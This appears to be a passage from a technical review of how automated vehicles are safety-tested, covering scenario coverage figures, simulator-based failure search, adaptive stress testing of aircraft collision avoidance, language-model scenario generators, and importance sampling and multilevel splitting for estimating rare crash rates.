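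They also tried the competency test on a real Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. A robotic platform carried a dummy car or a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, five for each of two skills. This is weak evidence, because if the cases were random samples of such encounters, a car that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten. The trial showed that testers can run the method on a commercial car without access to its software.

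### What "100 per cent coverage" can mean

*Coverage* is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes. A coverage figure means little unless readers know how the situations were counted.

Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100 per cent coverage from just over 1,000 simulated runs. They varied five parameters of encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, divided into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values respectively. Each parameter scored 100 per cent because every one of its values appeared in at least one run. The overall score is the average of these five scores.

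Nine runs would be enough for the same score, because no parameter has more than nine values. The first run could use the first value of every parameter, the second run the second value, and so on. Covering every *pair* of values would take at least 72 runs, because the two longest lists form 8 × 9 pairs. The five lists together have 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can cover at most 6.6 per cent of them.

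Testing pairs of values would catch many failures that testing single values misses, such as the one behind Waymo's flood recall, which combined deep water with a fast road. It could still miss failures that need three or four conditions at once. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87 per cent of the combinations they had identified as critical. This figure is more informative than the 100 per cent, but it depends on how well they identified the critical combinations.

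### From "all passed" to "safe"

Even if a car passes every scenario in a large catalogue, several other things must be true before its developer can conclude that it is safe.

A car should pass a test only if it behaved safely. In the Michigan test, any run without a collision counted as a pass, including 6 of 150 runs at a crosswalk in which Autoware drove through less than a second after the pedestrian had cleared its path. Each case also needs repeated runs, because learned systems don't always behave the same way twice. A car that crashes in a fifth of its attempts at one case has about an even chance of getting through three runs without a crash.

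The tested values also have to represent the values in between. The Michigan method explicitly assumes that a passed case is evidence about similar cases, over a wider range if the case was easy than if it was hard. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The test's stated 95 per cent confidence therefore depends on an assumption about how smoothly the car's behaviour changes between cases. The roundabout fault they reported appeared at some vehicle positions but not at others very close by, so this assumption can fail.

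The parameters must also include everything that affects the outcome. Whatever the testers don't vary stays fixed, often without anyone deciding that it should. If the simulated pedestrian always wore blue, a scenario that varied only speed, angle and distance could run a million times without revealing that the perception system in Koopman's example had trouble with yellow clothing.

Finally, the catalogue has to contain every kind of situation that matters. The 14 Michigan skills correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021, which leaves out more than a third. Nor does this mean that the test covers 63.3 per cent of dangerous situations, because crashes of the same type can have different causes. For example, one rear-end collision may happen because a phone distracted the driver, and another because the sun blinded the driver.

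Situations missing from the catalogue can limit how far testing reduces the failure rate. Let *u* be the share of encounters that the catalogue leaves out, *p* the failure probability in the encounters it includes, and *q* the failure probability in the rest. The overall failure probability is (1 − *u*)*p* + *uq*. If *u* is 1 per cent and *q* is one in a thousand, the car fails in at least one encounter in 100,000, even if testing has reduced *p* to zero. More runs of the listed scenarios can't lower that figure. A car that passes a scenario in simulation must also be able to pass it on a real road.

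A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. One realistic scenario that the car cannot handle disproves the claim that it handles all of them. Catalogues are also a good way to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues that without a theory of coverage there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. In conventional engineering, he says, testers use a coverage criterion to determine when they have exercised all the possible dangerous situations, but nobody has managed to construct one for automated driving. 肖 (2026) reports these views in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

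Sifakis also dismisses an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Such a number is meaningless, he argues, unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's configuration. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, before anyone varies the traffic or the weather. (Sifakis advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, so he evidently doesn't consider the problem hopeless.)

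Conventional software testing doesn't fully meet his standard either. A common criterion is that the tests must execute every line of the program. For example, a program might calculate an average by adding up a list of numbers and dividing by how many there are. A single test with the numbers 2 and 4 executes every line, but the program still fails on an empty list because it divides by zero. Testers can still use line coverage to find the parts of the program they have never run, but they have no equivalent list of situations on the road.

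The best reply to Sifakis is that a safety claim can rest on a failure rate measured in ordinary driving, which doesn't require a list of situations. Waymo's injury record supports such a claim about the roads where its cars have driven. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that predetermined scenarios are not enough for testing before release, and that testers should estimate an overall crash rate.

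The reply works much better for cars already in service than for new ones, which haven't yet driven enough miles. A simulator can provide an estimate before release, but the estimate covers only situations that the simulated traffic can produce, so it has the same coverage problem. Sifakis therefore goes too far if he means that no claim about a robotaxi's safety can have a scientific basis, but his objection is sound for a car that has not yet driven on public roads.

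### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

Testers can't list the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often to expect one. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose that a company sorts 10,000 recorded encounters into kinds, and that 120 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing rule puts the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind at

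120/10,000 = 1.2 per cent.

If one of the 10,000 records is removed at random and treated as the next encounter, it will be new to the other 9,999 only if its kind appeared once in the full set. This is true of 120 records, so the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 1.2 percent. Random variation would typically change this estimate by no more than two or three tenths of a percentage point. The method assumes that the records are independent and that the next encounter comes from the same traffic, so records from Phoenix cannot be used to estimate how many new kinds a car will meet in a snowy city.

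The answer also depends on how the company defines a kind. If it counts every cut-in as the same kind, few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be low. Separating cut-ins by vehicle type, weather and lane will produce more one-offs and raise the estimate. If the company describes each encounter to the nearest centimetre, all 10,000 will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. A company could improve its figure just by merging categories, so it should set the definitions before it counts.

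The 1.2 per cent does not measure danger either. The next new kind of situation might be a carnival float that the car passes without difficulty, or a flooded underpass. The rule can help to estimate *u* in the earlier formula, but not *q*.

The estimate would be more relevant if it counted only unsafe surprises. In both of Koopman's imaginary worlds, a billion miles contain about 1,000 of them. In the world with 100 kinds, nearly every kind will have appeared several times, so the rule gives almost no chance that the next surprise will be new. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be one-offs, so the estimated chance is 99 per cent. A company could in principle tell from its own records which world it is in, but not early on. After 10 million miles it would have recorded about ten unsafe surprises, nearly all of them one-offs in either world.

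## Searching a simulator for failures

A scenario with ten parameters has far too many combinations of values to simulate, and most of them would be uneventful. In a *failure search*, also called falsification, a program uses the results so far to choose which combination to run next.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word *disturbance* for anything in the surroundings that a search program can vary over time, such as another driver's braking or a gust of wind. They separate three tasks: finding any series of disturbances that makes the system fail, finding the most likely one, and estimating the total probability of failure. Suppose only three traffic patterns would make a car crash, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other two with 1 in a million each. A search for any failure can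 stop at the first pattern it finds, but a search for the most likely failure has to find the 1-in-10,000 pattern. To calculate the total probability, which is 1.02 in 10,000, a tester has to account for all three.

A method that estimates the total probability of failure also finds individual failures, so *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that it can serve for all three tasks. But engineers who only want a fault to fix can usually find one with much less simulation.

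### Turning a requirement into a score

When nearly every run passes, a search program needs a score that falls as the danger grows, because pass/fail results don't show which passing runs came close to failing. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides such a score.

Suppose a simulated car must always keep at least 2 metres away from a cyclist. As the car overtakes, the distance between them, measured once a second, is 8.0, 4.5, 2.6 and 3.9 metres. Subtracting 2 gives margins of 6.0, 2.5, 0.6 and 1.9. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the score for the run is the smallest margin, 0.6. A run with distances of 8.0, 4.1, 1.7 and 3.2 metres would score −0.3. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke the rule.

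The other operators in the language work similarly. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, because the condition has to hold only once. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. For example, a rule might require two aircraft to always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically, the margins are −200 and 80, so the score at that moment is 80.

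Mixing units can mislead the search. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from the cyclist and below 50 km/h, and it passes at 1.5 metres and 53 km/h. The margins are −0.5 and −3, so the combined score is the lower of the two, −3. The program can lower this score by making the car go faster, but not by bringing the car closer to the cyclist. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but they may not know the range of each one in advance, as Corso and colleagues point out.

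### Choosing the next run

*Bayesian optimisation* suits scenarios with a few parameters and a slow simulator. It builds a cheap approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate model, and uses it to pick each run:

1. Simulate a handful of runs spread across the parameter ranges, and score each one.
2. Fit the surrogate to the scores. For every combination not yet tried, it predicts a score and gives a standard deviation, which is small near past runs and large far away from them.
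3. Pick the combination with the lowest value of, for example, the predicted score minus two standard deviations.
4. Simulate that combination, add its score to the data, and repeat until a run fails or the budget runs out.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 0.8 for a cut-in with a 12-metre gap, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.5 for one with a 25-metre gap, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The rule gives 0.6 for the shorter gap and −0.5 for the longer one, so the program simulates the longer gap next. The surrogate's prediction for that gap is safer, but much less certain.

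Applied Intuition's *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases* (2021) describes a similar method for a left turn across traffic with two other road users. Random sampling might need to try thousands of combinations to find a failure. The company says it can save as much as 90 per cent of the simulation cost by approximating the time to collision and searching that approximation, but it sells simulation software and gives no experiment to support the figure. It also says the method works best when the results are "well-behaved" and the same inputs always produce the same result. A smooth approximation could easily have missed the roundabout fault in Autoware, because that fault depended on the vehicles' exact positions.

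*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scenarios and simulates them all, without using a surrogate. It then combines those with the lowest scores in pairs. A new scenario might take the other cars' movements in the first half-minute from one parent and in the second half-minute from the other. The program then makes small random changes, such as altering a car's speed, and simulates the new generation. These changes help because a search that only refines its best scenario can get stuck on a near miss that no small adjustment turns into a crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) describes one such program, PAFOT, which divides the space around the car under test into eight cells and evolves the way other cars move between them.

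### Adaptive stress testing

Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search usually treat a whole run as one long list of numbers, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Adaptive stress testing* instead chooses disturbances one step at a time. A learning program, called the agent, controls the surroundings and searches for likely ways to make the system under test fail. The search favours likely failures because another driver can nearly always cause a crash with an unlikely swerve at the last moment.

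At each step, the agent receives a reward of log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the disturbance it chose, according to a model of the surroundings. It receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the steps' combined probability, so a higher sum means a more likely run. For example, three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a combined probability of 0.025, and their rewards total −3.7. Steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 have a combined probability of 0.0008, and their rewards total −7.1. If both runs end in a crash, the first scores higher because it doesn't include the very unlikely step.

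In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used an agent that builds a tree of choices. In each simulation, the agent follows branches that have earned high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a branch, finishes the run with random disturbances, and then updates the estimated reward of every branch it used. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) moved the method from aircraft to cars and replaced the tree with a neural network. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and needed less simulation to find them.

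### An experiment with aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The American aviation regulator was developing the system and gave the researchers a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see, so the agent controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers could replay any failure.

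In the main test, two aircraft started from positions likely to bring them close together. A statistical model based on American radar data generated the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots followed a first instruction after five seconds and any later one after three. A failure meant the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The agent could run 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions, and it found a failure from 18 of those positions.

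In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the two came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures required very aggressive flying. Lee and colleagues thought some of these were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

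A separate test with three aircraft ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions and found failures from 25 of them. In some failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so they kept converging at similar heights. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. The search found this real design problem without guidance on where to look, which is good evidence that the method works.

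Lee and colleagues compared the agent with random search by giving both the same computing time on a laptop, again from 100 starting positions with two aircraft. The agent found more failures as the time increased, while random search found none at any of the time limits they tried. The comparison doesn't show whether Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search would have done as well as the agent.

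The agent was trying to cause failures, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite an ordinary simulation of nearly six million encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X let aircraft come that close in only about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters.

They also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it replaces. The agent controlled two simulators at once, and its reward was highest when one system failed and the other didn't. In searches from 2,700 starting positions, it found a failure of only ACAS X in 10 and a failure of only TCAS in 22. A car developer could use the same approach after each software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

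### Language models that write scenarios

Recent work uses language models to propose scenarios. In Ghazal and colleagues' system, a small model called the student writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives two other cars a speed and one of PAFOT's eight cells for every ten seconds of a one-minute run. This allows about 69 billion patterns of cells, not counting the choice of speeds. The CARLA simulator runs the scenarios, and the student receives the latest results before it writes more. If the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving, a more capable model called the teacher suggests what the student should change.

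Ghazal and colleagues tested CARLA's built-in autopilot on one map, with target speeds of 60 mph and 48 mph. On average, 91 per cent of their scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79 per cent for PAFOT and 64 per cent for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. PAFOT produced more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136 for their method, but its results varied greatly between runs at 60 mph.

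The results don't show that the teacher helps. At 60 mph, the scenarios written after its advice produced 77 per cent of the collisions, but they also made up 78 per cent of the scenarios. Without advice, 93 per cent of the student's scenarios ended in a collision, and with advice 91 per cent did. This comparison is slightly biased against the teacher, which gives advice only when progress has stalled. The study also didn't compare the language models with a program that moves the cars at random. Two cars that spend a minute moving randomly around a third might hit it often, so it isn't clear how much of the 91 per cent is due to the language models.

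*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds scenarios around the weaknesses of a particular driving network. It records which parts of the camera image the network relies on, how uncertain its commands are and how abruptly they change. A model that can interpret images and text then diagnoses the problem, such as braking too late for an oncoming car, and a language model writes scenarios that target it. The driving network then trains on those scenarios. The method requires access to the network's internals, which an outside tester often won't have.

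Before the extra training, four driving networks completed between 22 and 37 per cent of a set of dangerous scenarios without an infraction. After training on SPHINX's scenarios, they completed between 86 and 93 per cent. They completed between 42 and 54 per cent after training on ChatScene's scenarios, and between 58 and 70 per cent after training on those of LLM-Attacker, another language-model system.

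These figures measure how useful the scenarios are for training, not how many failures each system finds for a given amount of simulation. Do and colleagues made no comparison with random, Bayesian or evolutionary search. They built the test set by pooling dangerous scenarios from the competing systems, so each system's training scenarios may have resembled part of the test. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but a test on scenarios from an independent source would be more convincing.

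### Repeated and unavoidable crashes

Failure searches often return many versions of the same failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of such methods. In adaptive stress testing, the reward causes this repetition. Every failure earns the same bonus, so once the agent has found one, it can gain more by making that failure slightly more likely than by looking for a different kind. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, confirm that the method tends to find similar failures and crashes that the car could not have avoided. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

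A program can also earn a reward for scenarios that differ from earlier ones, but then someone has to define "different". Ghazal and colleagues count two scenarios as different if any car is in a different cell or a different 10 mph speed band at any step. By this measure, their system found about 405 distinct failures per run at 60 mph, out of about 409 collisions. Nearly every collision counts as new, even if all of them happened because the autopilot brakes too late. The count doesn't show how many separate faults there are to fix, which engineers would rather know.

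Ghazal and colleagues identify unavoidable crashes by checking the last two seconds before each collision. They label a collision avoidable if, at any moment in those two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space beside it or enough clear road ahead to stop. For a speed *v* in metres per second, they set the stopping distance at *v*²/13 + 1.5 metres, or about 57 metres at 60 mph. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

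| Method and target speed | Collisions per simulated hour | Share labelled avoidable | Avoidable collisions per simulated hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Teach-to-Crash*, 60 mph | 128 | 40 per cent | 51 |
| PAFOT, 60 mph | 162 | 31 per cent | 50 |
| *Teach-to-Crash*, 48 mph | 145 | 80 per cent | 116 |
| PAFOT, 48 mph | 197 | 31 per cent | 61 |

Per simulated hour, the language models and the evolutionary search found avoidable collisions at about the same rate at 60 mph, and the language models found nearly twice as many at 48 mph. This measure leaves out the time and cost of running the language models, which the study doesn't report. The check for whether a collision was avoidable is also crude. A car with 5 metres of free space beside it a tenth of a second before impact counts as able to avoid the crash, though no car could move over that quickly. Ghazal and colleagues call the "avoidable"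 label weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

Another way to reduce useless crashes is to penalise or reject implausible behaviour, for example by making the simulated drivers follow traffic laws. Such rules can be too strict, because real drivers break traffic laws. SPHINX is supposed to reject scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable, and Do and colleagues give the example of a vehicle driving the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But wrong-way drivers are one of the five types of danger in their test, and the retrained networks handled at least 80 per cent of them. A filter that removed every wrong-way driver would hide a real danger that a car can often avoid.

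### When a search finds nothing

In the main aircraft test, the agent found no failure from 82 of the 100 starting positions. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether failure was impossible from those positions or the agent had missed it.

A search that finds no failures doesn't put a limit on the failure rate either, because the 3/*p* rule applies only to a random sample of traffic, and the runs a search program picks are not one. A long search without a failure is still somewhat reassuring, particularly if the same program quickly finds faults that engineers have planted in the software.

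Testers can also measure how evenly the runs fill the space of possible disturbances. One measure, described in the survey by Corso and colleagues, is the size of the largest region that contains no run. If that region is small, it leaves little room for an undiscovered failure, unless the system's behaviour changes suddenly between similar situations, as it did at the roundabout. Keeping the region small takes an enormous number of runs when there are many parameters.

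A failure the search finds is certain only for the simulated system, so engineers still have to check whether the real car or ship has the same fault.

The search can also vary only the parameters available to it, which in *Teach-to-Crash* were the speeds and cells of two cars. A language model with more freedom might well suggest Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, since it has learned from descriptions of many different situations. But the simulator would need a worker who can hold and turn a sign, and the requirements would have to include a rule that the car must wait. Without that rule, a car that stopped, drove on too early and hit nobody would get a good score.

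## Estimating the probability of rare failures in simulation

A failure search might show that a car crashes when another driver runs a red light at a certain moment, but it cannot show how often to expect that crash. To estimate this, testers need a *traffic model*, a statistical model that uses recorded traffic to estimate how often other road users behave in each way. They can then simulate traffic in which each behaviour occurs at its estimated rate, and count the crashes.

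### The cost of counting crashes

Let μ be the probability that a simulated run ends in a failure. After *n* independent runs, the estimate of μ is the share that failed. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of μ, is

√((1 − μ)/(*n*μ)) ≈ 1/√(*n*μ).

Since *n*μ is the number of failures to expect, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the testers see. A relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. If a run fails once in a million times, 100 failures take about 10⁸ runs. In general, a relative error of ε takes about 1/(με²) runs, so a car that is ten times safer needs ten times as many. (Even with 10⁸ runs, the estimate lands within 10 per cent of the truth only about two times in three. Raising that to 95 times in 100 takes nearly four times as many runs.)

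Complete driving software is far too slow for this. When Liu and colleagues tested Autoware at the University of Michigan, about 3,500 simulated laps took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 10⁸ laps would take about 3,000 years.

### Importance sampling

Testers can make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in the traffic model, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

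μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all situations. Now let *q*(*x*) be the probability of the same situation in the altered traffic. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

μ = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered traffic, in which each failure counts as *p*/*q* and each success as zero. Testers can therefore estimate it by drawing runs from *q*, adding up *p*/*q* for the failures, and dividing by the number of runs. The only formal requirement is that *q* can produce every failure that *p* can.

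Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's only fault is that it hits 2 per cent of the drivers who run a red light in front of it. In the traffic model, such a driver appears in one run in 20,000, so μ is 0.02/20,000, or 10⁻⁶. The testers alter the traffic so that such a driver appears in half of the runs. Each run with such a driver has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2) = 10⁻⁴. The car now fails in 1 per cent of runs, and multiplying this rate by the weight gives the correct answer, 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

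Because every failure has the same weight, the relative error after *n* runs is √(0.99/(0.01*n*)). It falls to 10 per cent after 9,900 runs, which contain about 99 failures. Counting crashes in ordinary traffic would have taken 10⁸ runs for the same error, about 10,000 times as many.

Realistic traffic is harder, because each run involves many choices by many drivers, and the run's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered choices. Suppose one driver makes 300 fifty-fifty choices in a run, and the testers shift the odds of each to 60:40. If those choices are unrelated to crashes, the variation they add to the weights multiplies the number of runs needed by about 200,000. Liu and Feng, in a longer version of their paper from 2022, cite a finding that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most tests of this kind had covered only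 simple scenarios. Testers therefore have to limit their changes to the few choices that matter.

### When the altered traffic leaves out a failure mode

To pick those few choices, testers must know what is dangerous for the car. Suppose the car in the example has another fault, unknown to the testers, that makes it hit a load fallen from a lorry once in a million ordinary runs. The true failure probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶.

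The testers made red-light runners common but did not do the same for fallen loads. Half of their runs still contain ordinary traffic, so a fallen-load crash happens about once in two million runs, and the chance of seeing one in 9,900 runs is about 1 in 200. If they don't see one, they see about 99 red-light crashes, estimate the failure probability at 10⁻⁶, and calculate a relative error of 10 per cent. The true probability is twice their estimate, but they can't tell this from their results.

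The method is still statistically unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions of the whole test would be correct. A fallen-load crash has a weight of about 2, so the one test in 200 that includes such a crash gives an estimate about 100 times too high. Most tests give underestimates, which these rare overestimates balance only over many repetitions. Achieving a true error of 10 per cent would take about 50 million runs, as many as counting crashes in ordinary traffic would need.

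*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* proves that this can happen. In its example, a single quantity follows a bell curve, failures lie in both tails, and the tester shifts the simulation towards one of them. The estimate settles on the probability of that tail alone, and the standard check on its error does not reveal the problem. The estimate can be too low by much more than a factor of two. If the tail the tester finds has a probability of one in a million, and the missed tail begins 10 per cent closer to the centre, the missed failures are nearly ten times as likely as the ones found.

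The proposed remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of estimating it directly. A neural network learns a region that contains all the failures, and probably some safe situations too, and importance sampling then gives the probability of the whole region. The upper limit is guaranteed only if any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption is reasonable for following distance, since a smaller gap is always worse, but it does not hold for Autoware's roundabout fault, which depended on the vehicles' exact positions.

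### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, does not require testers to decide in advance which behaviour to make common. They need only a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and anything else on the road. The method works in rounds:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs of ordinary traffic and record the smallest distance in each.
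2. Find the threshold that separates the closest 10 per cent of runs from the rest, say 8 metres. Keep those 100 runs and discard the other 900.
3. Refill the set to 1,000 with copies of the survivors. Each copy starts from the moment when its distance fell below 8 metres and continues with new random behaviour from the traffic model.
4. Find the threshold for the closest 10 per cent of the new set, say 5 metres, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero, which is a collision.
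5. Multiply the shares that survived each round. If it took six rounds to reach a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

The multiplication works because a car cannot hit something without first coming within 8 metres of it, and then within 5. The probability of a collision is therefore the probability that a car comes within 8 metres, times the probability that a car that has come within 8 metres also comes within 5, and so on. Each of these probabilities is about a tenth, which is easy to estimate. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) uses the same method to price financial derivatives that depend on rare events.

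Achieving a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 5,400 runs per round, or about 30,000 in total, if all the copies were independent. Copies of the same run resemble one another, so the real number is higher by an amount that is hard to predict.

Splitting can also miss a failure mode. Suppose a load falls off a lorry in one ordinary run in 100,000. The first 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no fallen loads. If the copies of a red-light run never turn into runs with a fallen load, every later round will consist of red-light runs, and the final estimate will again be half the true probability. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier paper on the upper-limit method, warns that splitting can underestimate like this without any sign of trouble. Repeating the whole procedure from new starting runs can reveal the problem if the failure mode survives in some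 repetitions and dies out in others, because the estimates will disagree, but not if it dies out every time.

### The curse of rarity

A neural network could learn from experience what a particular car handles badly and choose which behaviour to make common, but it would have so few informative examples that both estimates and learning signals would be extremely noisy. Liu and Feng described the same problem in training driving software and call it the "curse of rarity".

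Suppose only one run in a million contains anything useful about crashes, and the network adjusts itself after each batch of 1,000 runs. About 999 batches in 1,000 contain nothing useful, so the network adjusts to chance differences between uneventful runs. The remaining batch contains one useful run, which makes up a thousandth of the batch but only a millionth of all runs, so the network adjusts to it about a thousand times too strongly. The same problem occurred with the fallen load in the importance sampling example, where the results were nearly always too low and occasionally far too high.

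Existing methods tend to handle either rare events or a large number of variables, but not both. Importance sampling works for rare events when there are few variables, while neural networks can handle many variables but need plenty of informative examples. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods of correcting for unbalanced training data in perception usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical data often exceeds a million to 1.

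One solution is to train only on the informative data, which first have to be identified. Software that is learning to drive, for example, needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn which actions determine whether the car crashes. And most of a run that ends in a crash may be uninformative, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

### Training traffic to test a car

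The group's current approach began with *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when another vehicle should do something dangerous. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error from rewards. "Dense" means that they removed uninformative moments from the training data.

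Every tenth of a second, the traffic model gives each nearby vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions, made up of 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. The program multiplies each probability by a rough estimate of the chance that the action leads to a crash within about a second. It then adds up the results for each vehicle to measure how dangerous that vehicle currently is.

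If no vehicle poses a danger, all the traffic behaves naturally and the training skips that moment. Otherwise, the program picks the most dangerous vehicle, and the network sets the probability, from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre. The other vehicles still behave naturally, so few choices are altered. For each crash, the network receives a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. It therefore learns to produce the most likely crashes often, because this keeps their weights low and the estimate precise.

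Skipping uninformative time steps made a large difference in a preliminary experiment, in which the network was trained only to cause crashes. The method discarded 99.3 per cent of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which kept them all, made no progress on the same task.

Feng and colleagues then compared how many runs it takes in each kind of traffic to measure a crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

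| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 metres of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A busy German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
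| Real car on the Mcity urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Mcity announced a speed-up of 1,000 times in its headline and a 99.99 per cent saving in its text, which is a factor of 10,000. Both figures are within the table's range. The speed-ups exclude the computation needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining, and testing was again about 1,000 times faster, so testers can use the same training for several systems.

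In the track tests, a Lincoln running Autoware drove with no other real vehicles around it, while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual ones by radio, so the car did not have to detect anything. Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model because, with the full model, even the faster method would have taken around 10,000 laps. The 117 laps at Mcity therefore show that testers can use the method with a real car, but they are weak evidence of how often that car would crash on a public road.

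The best check on accuracy comes from the 400-metre highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in ordinary traffic. The crash rate agreed with the one from the trained traffic, but the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, and a count that small typically varies by about 16 per cent by chance. The two rates could therefore still agree even if the trained traffic missed a failure mode responsible for a tenth of the crashes.

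Feng and colleagues also encountered the missed-failure problem. When they trained the network only on traffic it had generated itself, it never learned about crashes that were missing from that traffic, and the test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by training it on traffic in which the chosen vehicle attacked with a fixed probability of 1 per cent and otherwise behaved naturally. They could demonstrate the error because they knew the correct rate from ordinary traffic. Someone testing a much safer car with complete driving software would have no such figure.

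### Work in 2025 and 2026

The group has since tried to make its traffic more realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) presents the simulator behind the Michigan assessment and explains that predefined scenarios cannot give a crash rate because their proportions differ from those of situations on the road. In the assessment papers of October 2026, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model fitted to ordinary driving may produce the wrong number of crashes because its data contain so few.

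The researchers therefore made their simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. They drew on studies of what causes crashes, which attribute about 41 per cent to failures of recognition, 33 per cent to bad decisions, 11 per cent to poor execution and 7 per cent to sleep. They then adjusted the probability of each mistake, by at most a factor of two at a time, and reran the simulation until the mix of crashes resembled that in real crash statistics. The simulated drivers ended up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

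This is an improvement on a model that has never been compared with crash data. But the close agreement comes mostly from the adjustment, so it is weak evidence that the model is accurate in other respects. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Any errors in the crash records, including the omission of crashes that drivers never reported, also carry over into the model.

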